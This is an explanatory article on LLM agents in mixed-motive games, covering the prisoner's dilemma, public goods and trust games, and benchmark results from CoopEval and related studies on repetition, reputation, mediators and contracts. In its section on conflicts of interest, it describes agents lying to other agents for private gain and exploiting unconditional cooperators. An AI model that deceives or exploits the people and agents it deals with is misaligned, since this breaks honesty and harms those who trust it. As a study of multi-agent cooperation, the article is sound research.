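# LLM agents in mixed-motive games: reputation, deception, exploitation and punishment

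## Why is cooperation harder when interests only partly coincide?

A large language model (LLM) becomes an agent when someone runs it in a loop in which it receives a text description of a situation, chooses an action or writes a message, receives the result, and chooses again. When several agents interact, the results for each depend on what the others do, and game theory is the standard mathematics for analyzing such situations. A game specifies the players, the actions available to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that represents how good the outcome is for that player.

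The most important feature of a game for cooperation is how far the players' payoffs rise and fall together. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) arranges games along a line from pure common interest, where whatever raises one player's payoff raises everyone's, to pure conflict, such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly coincide and partly clash, fill the large space between. There are 144 distinct games with two players and two actions each, if games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the four outcomes, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

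Research on teams mostly uses a strict form of common interest, the common-payoff game, in which every player receives the same reward. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, use a football team to show how a small change in rewards can create mixed motives. Teammates who only want to win will pass the ball whenever a pass makes a goal more likely. If each player also receives a bonus for scoring personally, the player with the ball may prefer to shoot. Team and personal interests still mostly agree, since goals win matches. But if the manager of the opposing side offers a far larger sum to the first player who scores an own goal, each player's interest runs against the team's. This is a social dilemma, in which all players do better if all cooperate, yet each has a reason to defect, which means benefiting from the others' cooperation without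 contributing.

To test LLM agents in such games, researchers have to describe the payoffs in text. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of LLM agents in social dilemmas, explains the rules and payoffs to each model and tells it to maximise its own total points. It leaves out the name of the game and replaces "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral labels, because models have read a lot about famous games and could otherwise recite a memorised answer. The model can give a probability for each action, and the experimenters' program then picks an action using those probabilities, because LLMs are bad at acting randomly.

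### One game, two ways of paying the players

The prisoner's dilemma is close to the smallest game that shows how separate interests affect cooperation. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In Tewolde and colleagues' version, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and the other player gains 2. The table compares the usual payoffs with those of a common-payoff game, which has the same actions but gives each player the sum of both players' usual payoffs.

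| First player | Second player | Separate payoffs | Each player receives the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 2, 2 | 4, 4 |
| cooperates | defects | 0, 3 | 3, 3 |
| defects | cooperates | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |
| defects | defects | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

With separate payoffs, defecting against a cooperator earns 3 and cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it earns more whatever the other player does, in this case by 1 point. No belief about the partner can therefore make cooperation the better reply. (One action weakly dominates another if it never earns less and sometimes earns more.) Two players who both reason correctly end with 1 point each, when they could have had 2 each. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent LLMs mostly defect when they play such a game once.

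If each player instead receives the sum of both players' payoffs, cooperating earns 4 points against a cooperator and 3 against a defector, while defecting earns 3 and 2. Cooperating is therefore better by 1 point whatever the other player does. The players need no trust or memory, and neither can gain by persuading the other to act differently.

Most real cases fall between the two columns. Suppose a player adds its partner's points, multiplied by a weight w, to its own. Whatever the partner does, cooperating lowers the player's own score by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, which the player values at 2w. Cooperation therefore dominates when w is above 1/2, and defection dominates when it is below. A player can care a good deal about its partner and still do best by defecting.

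The weight a player gives to the other's points also matters when interpreting experiments. Tewolde and colleagues point out that these games are dilemmas only if the stated payoffs capture everything the player cares about. An LLM that cooperates in a single prisoner's dilemma may have misread the payoff table. It may also value the other player's points because of its training, in which case its actual payoffs differ from the stated ones. Experimenters can't tell which from the choice alone, which is one reason they tell the model to maximise its own points and then look at its stated reasoning.

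A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma with separate payoffs, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, and moving from it to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement. Both players would gain from the move, but neither will make it alone, and if both were cooperating, each would have a reason to defect.

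### Larger groups, unequal roles, and a game of pure nerve

The public goods game extends the problem beyond two players. Each of three players has 1 point and decides whether to put it in a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among all three, whether or not they contributed. Each contributed point therefore returns half a point to every player, so the group gains half a point and the contributor loses half a point. Each player ends with 1.5 points if all contribute and 1 if none do. A lone free-rider ends with 2, while the two contributors get 1 each, the same as if no one had contributed. Not contributing is the dominant strategy, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but here one free-rider harms several people at once, and a player who responds by contributing less harms the other contributor as well as the free-rider.

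In Tewolde and colleagues' variant of the trust game, an investor has already entrusted 1 point to a trustee and decides whether to add another 4. The trustee's business quadruples the points it holds, and the trustee chooses whether to split the proceeds or keep them, without seeing the investor's decision. If the investor adds the 4 points and the trustee shares, each gets 10. If the trustee keeps everything instead, the investor gets nothing and the trustee gets 20. If the investor holds back and the trustee keeps everything, both get 4. The trustee does better by keeping, whatever the investor does. The investor's better choice depends on the trustee, because investing yields more than holding back if the trustee shares (10 against 6) but less if the trustee keeps everything (0 against 4). Only the trustee is tempted to take advantage of the other player, and the investor has reason to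 hold back only after working out that the trustee will do so.

Cooperation can fail even when neither player is tempted to exploit the other. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or hunt hares alone. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives each hunter 4 points if both hunt the stag and 1 if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 3. Each hunter does best by matching the other's choice, so both-stag and both-hare are Nash equilibria. Both-stag is a Pareto improvement on both-hare, but players can fail to reach it because they doubt that the other will hunt the stag.

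Talk works differently in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, a player who promises to hunt the stag has a reason to do so if the partner believes the promise. The promise still doesn't prove that the player will hunt the stag, because a hare hunter also does better when the partner goes for the stag (3 points against 1). In the prisoner's dilemma, defection remains dominant for both players even if a promise to cooperate is believed. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk because sending them does not change the payoffs and they bind nobody. Tewolde and colleagues leave cheap talk out of their list of mechanisms that can sustain cooperation for this reason. In the same study, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to settle on the better equilibrium even in the stag hunt.

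### How repetition can make cooperation rational

Everything so far assumes that the players meet only once. If they meet again, each can base its next choice on how the other has treated it. This is called direct reciprocity.

For repetition to sustain cooperation, the players must not know which round is the last. If they knew, both would defect in that round because defecting could have no later consequences. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The usual solution is a continuation probability δ, the chance after each round that another follows. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − δ), or 5 when δ is 0.8.

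Now consider a strategy known as grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for ever. If both players follow it in the prisoner's dilemma, each expects

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

A player who defects at once against grim trigger gets 3 in the first round and, with both sides defecting from then on, 1 in every later round:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting at once when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.8, cooperating earns 10 points and defecting at once earns 7. Defecting later does not help, because the player faces the same comparison in every round.

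The threshold depends on how much a player gains by defecting compared with what they stand to lose afterwards. In the three-player public goods game, a defector gains half a point once and then loses half a point a round, so the threshold is again 1/2. In the trust game, the trustee gains 10 points by keeping the proceeds but then gets 4 points a round instead of 10, which raises the threshold to 5/8. Tewolde and colleagues set δ at 0.8 in their main experiments, well above all of these thresholds. They show each agent only the last three rounds, but that is long enough for retaliation to outweigh the gain from defecting. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 1 point by defecting and then loses 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or about 1.95 points in expectation, over three rounds of mutual defection. A single round of retaliation would not be enough, because the expected loss would be only 0.8 points.

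Grim trigger's threat to defect forever after any defection is credible. Once somebody has defected, each player expects the other to keep defecting, and the best reply to that is to defect too, so neither player would do better by abandoning the threat. Game theorists call such a set of strategies a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that the strategies are in equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches if everyone cooperates.

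This result has two limitations. First, cooperation is only one possible equilibrium of the repeated game. Defecting in every round, whatever happens, is another, and two strangers can't work out from the calculation which one they are in. Second, grim trigger never forgives, so a single misreading or random slip ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, recovers more easily but can still lock two players into a long exchange of retaliation after a single defection. Baumann (2022) notes in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* that more generous variants, which let some defections pass, can do better for this reason. How much to forgive depends on how often defections are accidents, which a player has to estimate from the partner's behaviour.

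### When defection is a course of behaviour

In a matrix game (one that fits in a payoff table), each player can see what the other did. Outside the laboratory, people and programs defect by doing too little or too much of something over time, rather than by making a single choice labelled "defect". Leibo and colleagues introduced the sequential social dilemma to model this.

Their definition starts from four payoffs in a two-player game: R, the reward each player gets when both cooperate; P, the punishment when both defect; S, the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector; and T, the temptation payoff for defecting on a cooperator. A table of these payoffs is a social dilemma if

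1. R > P, so that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection;
2. R > S, so that mutual cooperation beats being the one who is exploited;
3. 2R > T + S, so that cooperating beats taking turns at exploiting each other;
4. T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

The prisoner's dilemma above has R = 2, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 3, and meets all four conditions, with both greed and fear. The stag hunt has only fear, so it still counts as a social dilemma under this definition, although Tewolde and colleagues treat it as a coordination problem, separate from their four dilemmas. Chicken, a third classic game, has only greed. A player wants to exploit a partner who gives way, but would rather give way than have both stand firm.

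Leibo and colleagues extend the inequalities to games that unfold over time. In such a game, the world can be in many states. Each player sees part of it and acts, and their joint actions change the world and give each player a reward. A player's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it sees. Leibo and colleagues take two separate sets of policies, one counted as cooperating and the other as defecting, and have pairs of policies play the game. The long-run payoffs from those matches give the values of R, P, S and T. The game is a sequential social dilemma if these payoffs satisfy the inequalities for at least one starting state.

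Cooperation here is a property of a whole policy rather than of a single move, and it is usually a matter of degree. To classify policies as cooperative or defecting, the researchers measure some behaviour, such as aggressiveness, and choose two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the upper one count as defecting, and those in between count as neither.

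In their Gathering game, two players walk around a grid and collect apples, each worth 1 point, which grow back after a delay. Each player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a while. Neither player gets any reward for the hit itself, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. Defecting means firing often, which the researchers measure as the number of shots divided by the time both players are in the game. A player earns more when both share peacefully than when both keep firing, but can earn even more by removing a peaceful rival. A player who never fires back at an aggressor earns the least.

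Cleanup, from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), is a public goods problem in the same style. Five players collect apples from a field, again for 1 point each. A separate body of water feeds the field and steadily fills with waste, which slows the growth of apples and, above a certain level, stops it. Each episode begins just past that level, so no apples grow until somebody leaves the field to clean. Cleaning earns the cleaner nothing directly, and whoever is in the field can collect the apples it makes possible, so each player has a reason to wait for somebody else to do it.

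A two-by-two table can't represent five players, so Hughes and colleagues restate the definition in terms of how many players cooperate. For each possible number of cooperators, they compare the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. The conditions on mutual cooperation stay the same. Fear means that defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating when few others cooperate, and greed means that it does so when many others cooperate. They checked that Cleanup meets this definition by removing some players' ability to clean and measuring everyone's payoffs.

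Hughes and colleagues also describe intertemporal dilemmas, in which defecting is the best policy over any sufficiently short horizon and the harm builds up later. In Cleanup, a player who stays among the apples does better than a cleaner for the next few steps, but apples run short once the water has filled with waste again. By then many actions by several players have contributed to the shortage, so it is hard for anyone, including the shirker, to trace it to shirking two hundred steps earlier. Learning algorithms face the same difficulty, known as temporal credit assignment. Agents trained on these games by simple trial and error for individual reward often end up defecting.

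Besides the delay, players have trouble telling who is cooperating. A player in Cleanup sees only a small window around itself, so players in the field cannot see who is cleaning the water elsewhere. Even a clear view may mislead if it is brief. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, had an LLM write programs to play ten-player Cleanup. When the aim was to raise the score of the worst-off player, the resulting programs mostly had the players take turns cleaning. Someone who watched one of those players for fifty steps might see it only pick apples, and could not tell whether it was free-riding or waiting for its turn to clean. Likewise, a shot in Gathering might be an attack, a reply to one, or a warning. Telling these apart takes a longer record and some idea of what the other player is trying to do. An LLM agent in a repeated matrix game is given that record as a list of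 moves, but in a sequential dilemma it would have to build the list itself.

The same study is also a good illustration of how far the difficulty depends on who is in charge. All ten players ran a single program, written to maximise a measure of welfare for the whole group. As Gallego points out, what remains is a scheduling problem, because no player in such a system has a separate interest to protect. The apples and the waste work as before. (Careless code that had each player look only to its own next few steps could still produce something that looked like free-riding.)

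### What the conflict of interest adds

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) reviews research that attributes failures of cooperation between self-interested agents mainly to information problems and commitment problems. In an information problem, the players know different things and may have reasons to mislead each other. In a commitment problem, they may know everything and still be unable to bind themselves to an outcome they would all prefer. Members of a common-payoff team often lack information too, but they have no reason to mislead each other and would gain nothing by breaking a promise. An agent in a mixed-motive game needs four skills, described below, that a team can largely do without.

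Reputation starts to matter when a player meets a stranger. In a common-payoff team, a player knows that a new partner wants the same thing it does. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player can't tell from the payoff table whether a stranger will return cooperation or never cooperate, so the best evidence is what the stranger did before. A player with a fixed partner can rely on its own memory, but when partners change, it needs to know how each new one treated others. Acting on that knowledge is called indirect reciprocity, and it gives everybody who expects to play again a reason to behave well even towards people they will never meet twice. Baumann adds that reputations must be accurate enough and widely enough known to make good behaviour worthwhile. Accuracy is hard to achieve because a bare list of moves doesn't distinguish defection on a known free-rider, which grim trigger prescribes, from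 any other defection. Judging a defection fairly also requires knowing whom it was aimed at, and perhaps whom that player had dealt with in turn. Teams keep track records too, but because teammates share a goal, these cover skill and habits, such as whether a new teammate is slow or used to a different convention.

When interests only partly coincide, agents also have a harder time knowing which messages to believe. In a common-payoff game, a false report lowers the liar's reward along with everyone else's, so a teammate may be mistaken or unclear but has no reason to lie. When players have separate payoffs, a lie can benefit the player who tells it. In Cleanup, for example, a player that stayed in the field gains by claiming it has been cleaning if the claim leads another player to clean in its place. Promises are unreliable for the same reason. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a player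 who means to cooperate and a player who means to defect both want their partner to cooperate, so both will promise to cooperate, and the promise by itself carries no information. An agent therefore has to check messages against what it can see and what the sender stands to gain. Because the players still share some interests, an agent that ignores all messages would miss honest warnings and offers that would have helped both sides.

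An agent that understands the situation correctly can still be exploited if it cooperates too readily. Exploitation here means a lasting payoff advantage that one player gains from another's cooperation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma at δ = 0.8, a player who always defects against an unconditional cooperator earns 15 points in expectation, and the cooperator earns nothing. Mutual cooperation would have earned the defector only 10, so a player who is known to cooperate unconditionally gives even a reasonable partner a motive to take advantage. Grim trigger limits the damage to the first round, leaving its user with 4 points and the defector with 7. Always defecting is safer still but gives up the most, because two such players get 5 points each, while two grim-trigger players get 10 each. An agent therefore needs to be ready to cooperate but also to stop at some point. Du and colleagues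 similarly describe the target for agents among strangers as reciprocal cooperation with like-minded partners together with robustness to attempts at exploitation. In a common-payoff game, a player can contribute nothing but cannot gain an advantage over its teammates by doing so, because all players receive the same payoff.

Punishment is the hardest of the four to supply. Two players can punish each other simply by refusing to cooperate, but in a larger group this also harms players who did nothing wrong. If a contributor in the three-player public goods game stops contributing in protest, the free-rider and the other contributor each lose half a point a round. This is why there is interest in costly punishment, where a player gives up some of its own payoff to lower that of one chosen player, as with the fine beam in Cleanup. In the public goods game, any reliable fine above half a point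 a round would make contributing the better choice. Suppose one such fine turned the free-rider into a contributor for the rest of the game. At δ = 0.8, four more rounds are expected, and in each the new contribution is worth half a point to every player, so the punisher could sacrifice up to 2 points without losing overall. But the third player gains the same 2 points without sacrificing anything, so each contributor would prefer that the other do the punishing. A player who cooperates but leaves the punishing to others is a second-order free-rider, and if every contributor does this, the original free-rider goes unpunished.

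Players must also decide how much to punish, which again raises the difficulty of recognising defection. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, warn that persistent punishment may undermine the punisher's own interests. In their method, the strength of the punishment depends on the severity of the defection and on a probability of punishing that changes over time, and a separate learned component judges whether a defection took place. A common-payoff team has little need for any of this, because fining a teammate lowers a reward that the punisher shares, and no teammate is tempted by a private gain that the fine could offset. Telling a teammate about its mistake sacrifices less of that reward.

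Teamwork is hard even when interests fully coincide. Researchers have built test beds around common-interest games such as Hanabi, a card game in which players see everybody's cards except their own, and Overcooked, in which cooks share a cramped kitchen. A team can have several equally good plans and fail because its members pick different ones. Members also see different parts of the situation and have to decide what to tell each other. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players. In one respect, learning is harder for a team than for agents with separate interests and individual rewards, as Du and colleagues explain, because a single shared reward does not show which agent's action earned it. An agent may therefore learn to do nothing while its teammates succeed.

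Mixed-motive games keep most of these difficulties and add a conflict of interest, which makes it especially hard to judge why a partner failed to cooperate. A partner that leaves the water dirty may be selfish, may not have seen the waste, or may have understood the plan differently. In a team, the remedy is always better information or a better plan. In a mixed-motive game, an agent that misjudges the cause may forgive a selfish partner, which invites more selfish behavior, or punish a confused one, which may end cooperation that both sides wanted.

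## Do LLM agents cooperate by default, and which rules of the game change that?

Most recent LLM agents defect in a one-shot dilemma when they are told to collect as many points as they can. CoopEval (Tewolde et al., International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) kept the games and instructions fixed and changed the rules around them. Depending on the rule, the agents achieved between 23 and 80 per cent of the gains from full cooperation.

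### The same dilemmas under different rules

The six agents in the benchmark run on five models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 used a low level of reasoning, and Gemini 3 Flash took part twice, once with reasoning and once without. The other two, GPT-4o and the small Qwen3-30B, are weaker models. Every combination of agents played each game three times, making more than 50,000 decisions in total. Three repeats are too few to say much about any single pairing, so the researchers base their claims on the totals.

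Three of the four dilemmas are the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the trust game described above. In the fourth, the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. If both ask for 5, both earn 5, but a seller who expects the other to ask for 5 can earn 6 by asking for 4. The other seller can anticipate this and ask for 3, and the reasoning continues until both ask for 2 and earn 2.

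To compare games with different payoffs, Tewolde and colleagues rescale the points so that a player gets 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma, those payoffs are 1 and 2 points, so an average of 1.77 points becomes 0.77. The scale measures earnings, not how often agents cooperate, and an individual agent can score above 1 or below 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects against a cooperator scores 2 on this scale, and the cooperator scores −1.

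The table gives the averages over all agents, with each game's points converted to this scale. The last column shows the average after a simulation, explained below, in which better-scoring models spread.

| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | All four | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One game, no mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
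| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the trust game column, the average shows how often investors invested but not how often trustees kept everything, because the two players get a total of 20 points whenever the investor adds the extra 4, whether or not the trustee shares, and 8 points otherwise.

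Without a mechanism, five of the six agents almost always defected. The sixth, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time (about a fifth of the time in the public goods game) and had an average score of −0.13 as a result.

In the repeated games, the same players met for 15 rounds, and each round counted 0.8 times as much as the one before, to simulate an 80% chance of the game continuing after each round. Repetition worked about as well as contracts in the two games with two players and two actions. It did much worse in the traveler's dilemma and in the public goods game, where a player can't withhold cooperation from just one free-rider. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of both.

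Under the reputation rules, agents changed partners at random every round and saw the new partner's last three rounds. In the fuller version, they also saw what that partner's earlier partners had done before. Scores were lower with this extra information, even though it should make it easier to tell a justified defection from a selfish one. Agents defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time on partners who had defected in the previous round, which makes sense, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. Raising the continuation probability (δ) seemed to lower scores as well, although it should make a good reputation more valuable. In the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler records, average earnings fell from 1.54 points at δ = 0.7 to 1.32 at δ = 0.9.

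### How a mediator works

A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of any player who delegates its move. Its plan is public, so players know beforehand what it will do in every case. In CoopEval, each agent first designs a mediator. The agents then vote for as many of the designs as they like, and the design with the most votes goes into the game. Each agent then chooses whether to delegate or play for itself.

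Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. A player's points are then:

| | Other delegates | Other defects | Other cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Defect | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Delegating to the mediator weakly dominates defecting, since it never earns less and earns more when the other player also delegates. The player doesn't have to trust anyone, because if the other player defects instead of delegating, the mediator defects as well.

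The design works only if the mediator does not cooperate for a player who delegates alone. Otherwise, delegating would be the same as cooperating unconditionally, and defection would again be the dominant choice. LLMs mostly got this right. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, joint delegation was a Nash equilibrium under 80 to 89 per cent of the proposed mediators. The rate was about 22 per cent lower in the other two games, mainly because of proposals from GPT-4o, Qwen and GPT-5.2.

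Some agents failed to use a good mediator. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was dominant but then picked an action at random to stay unpredictable. It scored only 0.24 under mediation, while Claude and both versions of Gemini scored about 0.86.

### How a contract works

A contract attaches a payment to each action. The payments are transfers between players, so they add nothing to the total payoff. The agents propose and vote on contracts as they do with mediators, and the winning contract takes effect only if every player signs it.

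A contract can make cooperation the strictly dominant action in the prisoner's dilemma. For example, a contract could require anyone who defects to pay the other player 2 points. If both cooperate, nobody pays and each gets 2. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and pays 2, which leaves 1, while the cooperator gets 0 plus the payment of 2. If both defect, the payments cancel and each gets 1. Cooperating therefore earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. Any payment above 1 point would have the same effect, because a player gains only 1 point by defecting without the contract.

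In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made contributing at least weakly dominant for everyone, and in the prisoner's dilemma 81 per cent did the same for cooperating. The trust game was harder. Claude's contracts worked there 83 per cent of the time, but no other model's worked more than about two thirds of the time. Agents signed the winning contracts at high rates, and choosing an action afterwards took simpler reasoning than under any other mechanism. Still, contracts may be difficult for weaker models. In the stag hunt, run as a check, contracts were the only mechanism that failed to solve the coordination problem for GPT-4o and Qwen.

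The gains from contracts were very uneven. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Nearly all of Claude's shortfall came from the public goods game. Claude earned 0.85 points there, less than the 1 point each player gets when nobody contributes, even though the group as a whole earned 1.44 of a possible 1.5. Contributions were therefore high, and a player who always contributed would have earned about 1.4 before any payments, so payments must have taken much of the difference from Claude. The margin of error on Claude's score is large (±0.62 points), so a few runs with very large payments may explain most of the loss. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts.

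### Equal in theory, unequal in practice

The theory does not predict such a gap between the rules. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every player prefers some outcome of a game to one of its Nash equilibria, mediation or contracts let the players get the payoffs of that outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium. The same holds for repetition and for the fuller version of reputation if the continuation probability is high enough. For the simpler reputation rule, and for the three-round histories that the agents saw, they prove only that the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, which may rest on threats that no player would want to carry out.

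The proofs all use the idea behind grim trigger. With mediation, for example, each player proposes the same good mediator, approves only that one, delegates to it if it wins, and defects if anything else wins. If everyone else follows this plan, a player who departs from it gets at most the mutual-defection payoff.

The theorem shows that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but not that players will reach it. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under each of these mechanisms. In the mediator example, a player whose partner defects gets 1 point whether it delegates or defects, so two defectors have no reason to change. A contract takes effect only if both players sign, so when both refuse, neither gains by signing alone.

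The ranking in the table plausibly reflects how much each rule requires an agent to believe about the others. Once a good contract is in force, cooperating is an agent's best choice whatever the others do. Delegating to a good mediator is never worse than defecting, but it does better only if the partner delegates too. In repeated games, cooperating is worthwhile only with a partner who will reciprocate. Reputation requires the most belief, because an agent has to expect that strangers will read its record, understand it and reward it. The agents' written reasoning fits this account. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort that reasoning into 15 kinds of justification, and uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies came up in 58 per cent of cases under reputation, far more often than under the other rules. Appeals to social welfare or trust almost never appeared in the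 games without a mechanism. When agents did cooperate, they mostly justified it by their own payoff.

### What happens when better-scoring models spread

The averages above assume that all six agents are equally common. In practice, users would probably drop agents that earn little and switch to ones that earn more. Replicator dynamics is a standard way to model this. Each type of agent has a share of the population, and at every step the shares of types that earn more than average grow while the others shrink. In CoopEval's version, the new share of type i is

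xᵢ′ = xᵢ · e^(0.1·fᵢ) / Σⱼ xⱼ · e^(0.1·fⱼ),

where xᵢ is its current share and fᵢ is what it earns against the current mix. The researchers started with equal shares and ran 1,000 steps.

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, this selection process nearly eliminates cooperation. In a population that is half cooperators and half defectors, a cooperator earns 1 point on average and a defector earns 2. The gap is 1 point whatever the mix, so the ratio of cooperators to defectors falls by about 10 per cent at each step. After 50 steps, fewer than 1 in 100 players cooperate, and average earnings have dropped from 1.5 points to almost 1. With real LLM agents, selection similarly pushed GPT-4o out, and the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

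Repeating the game can make cooperation spread instead of defection. With δ = 0.8, as worked out earlier, two grim-trigger players earn 10 points each and two constant defectors earn 5 each. When the two types meet, the grim-trigger player earns 4 and the defector 7. In an evenly split population, grim trigger therefore averages 7 points and constant defection 6, so grim trigger spreads. As it spreads, both types meet more grim-trigger players and earn more, but grim trigger's average rises faster, so its lead grows.

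Whether grim trigger beats defection depends on the starting mix, however. If p is the share of grim-trigger players, they earn 10p + 4(1 − p) and defectors earn 7p + 5(1 − p), so grim trigger does better only when p is above a quarter. Below that, defection takes over. The near-perfect scores of 0.99 and 1.00 after selection therefore depend partly on the six agents having already included enough conditional cooperators.

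Selection also changed how the agents ranked. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen fell from the second-best score to the second-worst as the population adapted. An agent that does well in a mixed population may depend on partners that selection will soon remove.

These simulations leave out both reputation rules, because agents under those rules change partners constantly and have no fixed payoff against each opponent. It is therefore unknown whether selection would raise cooperation under the weakest mechanism. The simulations also include only six existing agents, not new ones designed to exploit the cooperators, which a determined user might build. Tewolde and colleagues leave fine-tuned and otherwise purpose-built agents to future work.

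### Does reasoning make models selfish?

Before CoopEval, the main explanation for selfish play was reasoning. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) first tested this explanation on GPT-4o in a one-shot, four-player public goods game. The pool doubles, so each contributed point returns half a point to every player, as in CoopEval's three-player game. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 per cent when it had to work through 15 reasoning steps first. Asking it to reconsider its first answer cut contributions by 58 per cent.

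They then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies, again with 100 trials for each game. The figures are percentages of trials in which the model cooperated.

| Model without and with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
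| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Reasoning reduced cooperation in all four model families, but by very different amounts. Claude hardly changed, and DeepSeek-V3 was already defecting almost every time without reasoning. The reasoning models from OpenAI and Google were also less willing to pay to punish unfair players, while the punishment results for Claude and DeepSeek were mixed.

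Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o and o1 agents play ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four, without telling them the number of rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than the GPT-4o agents in the same group, and GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on. In groups with two of each, cooperation fell from 57.5 per cent to below 50 per cent. As in the one-shot selection result, a user choosing an agent for such a group would prefer o1, even though each added o1 lowers the group's total earnings.

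In CoopEval, however, two of the three agents without built-in reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash in its basic mode and Qwen, defected in one-shot games just as the reasoning agents did. The exception was the older GPT-4o. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that companies now train all their models on text produced by earlier reasoning models, which would lead even models that answer immediately to defect. This is a guess, and the two studies differ in their prompts as well as their models. The reasoning steps in the first experiment are also a problem. GPT-4o generated them itself, and in the example Li and Shirado give, the last of five steps tells the model to "ensure self-interest", so the model received a goal as well as more time to think.

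### Do these results measure the instruction or the agent?

The same worry applies to CoopEval, which tells agents to maximise their own points. An agent that then defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is following instructions, so its choice reveals little about what it would do without them. This makes the score of 0.07 weak evidence of the agents' character. The comparison between rules is less affected, because the instruction stayed the same while the score rose to 0.80.

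*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) shows how much an instruction can change a single model's behavior. In its experiments, Gemini Pro agents bid for shares of a resource. In the two-player case, the whole resource is worth 2 points to each agent, each gets a share in proportion to its bid, and both pay what they bid. At the Nash equilibrium, both bid 0.5, get half the resource and gain 0.5 points after paying. If both bid 0.1, they still get half each but gain 0.9 points.

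- With orders to maximise the payoff of the current round only, the agents settled at the Nash equilibrium.
- With orders to maximise the total over many rounds, they changed their play slowly and cautiously, and the result depended on where they happened to start.
- With a prompt that explained the benefit of low bids and told them to signal, match low bids and punish high ones, they came close to the best joint outcome.

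Yao and colleagues conclude that LLM agents tend to cooperate when they have the chance. But the last prompt describes a reciprocal strategy almost completely, so the result is better evidence that Gemini can follow such a strategy than that it would choose one.

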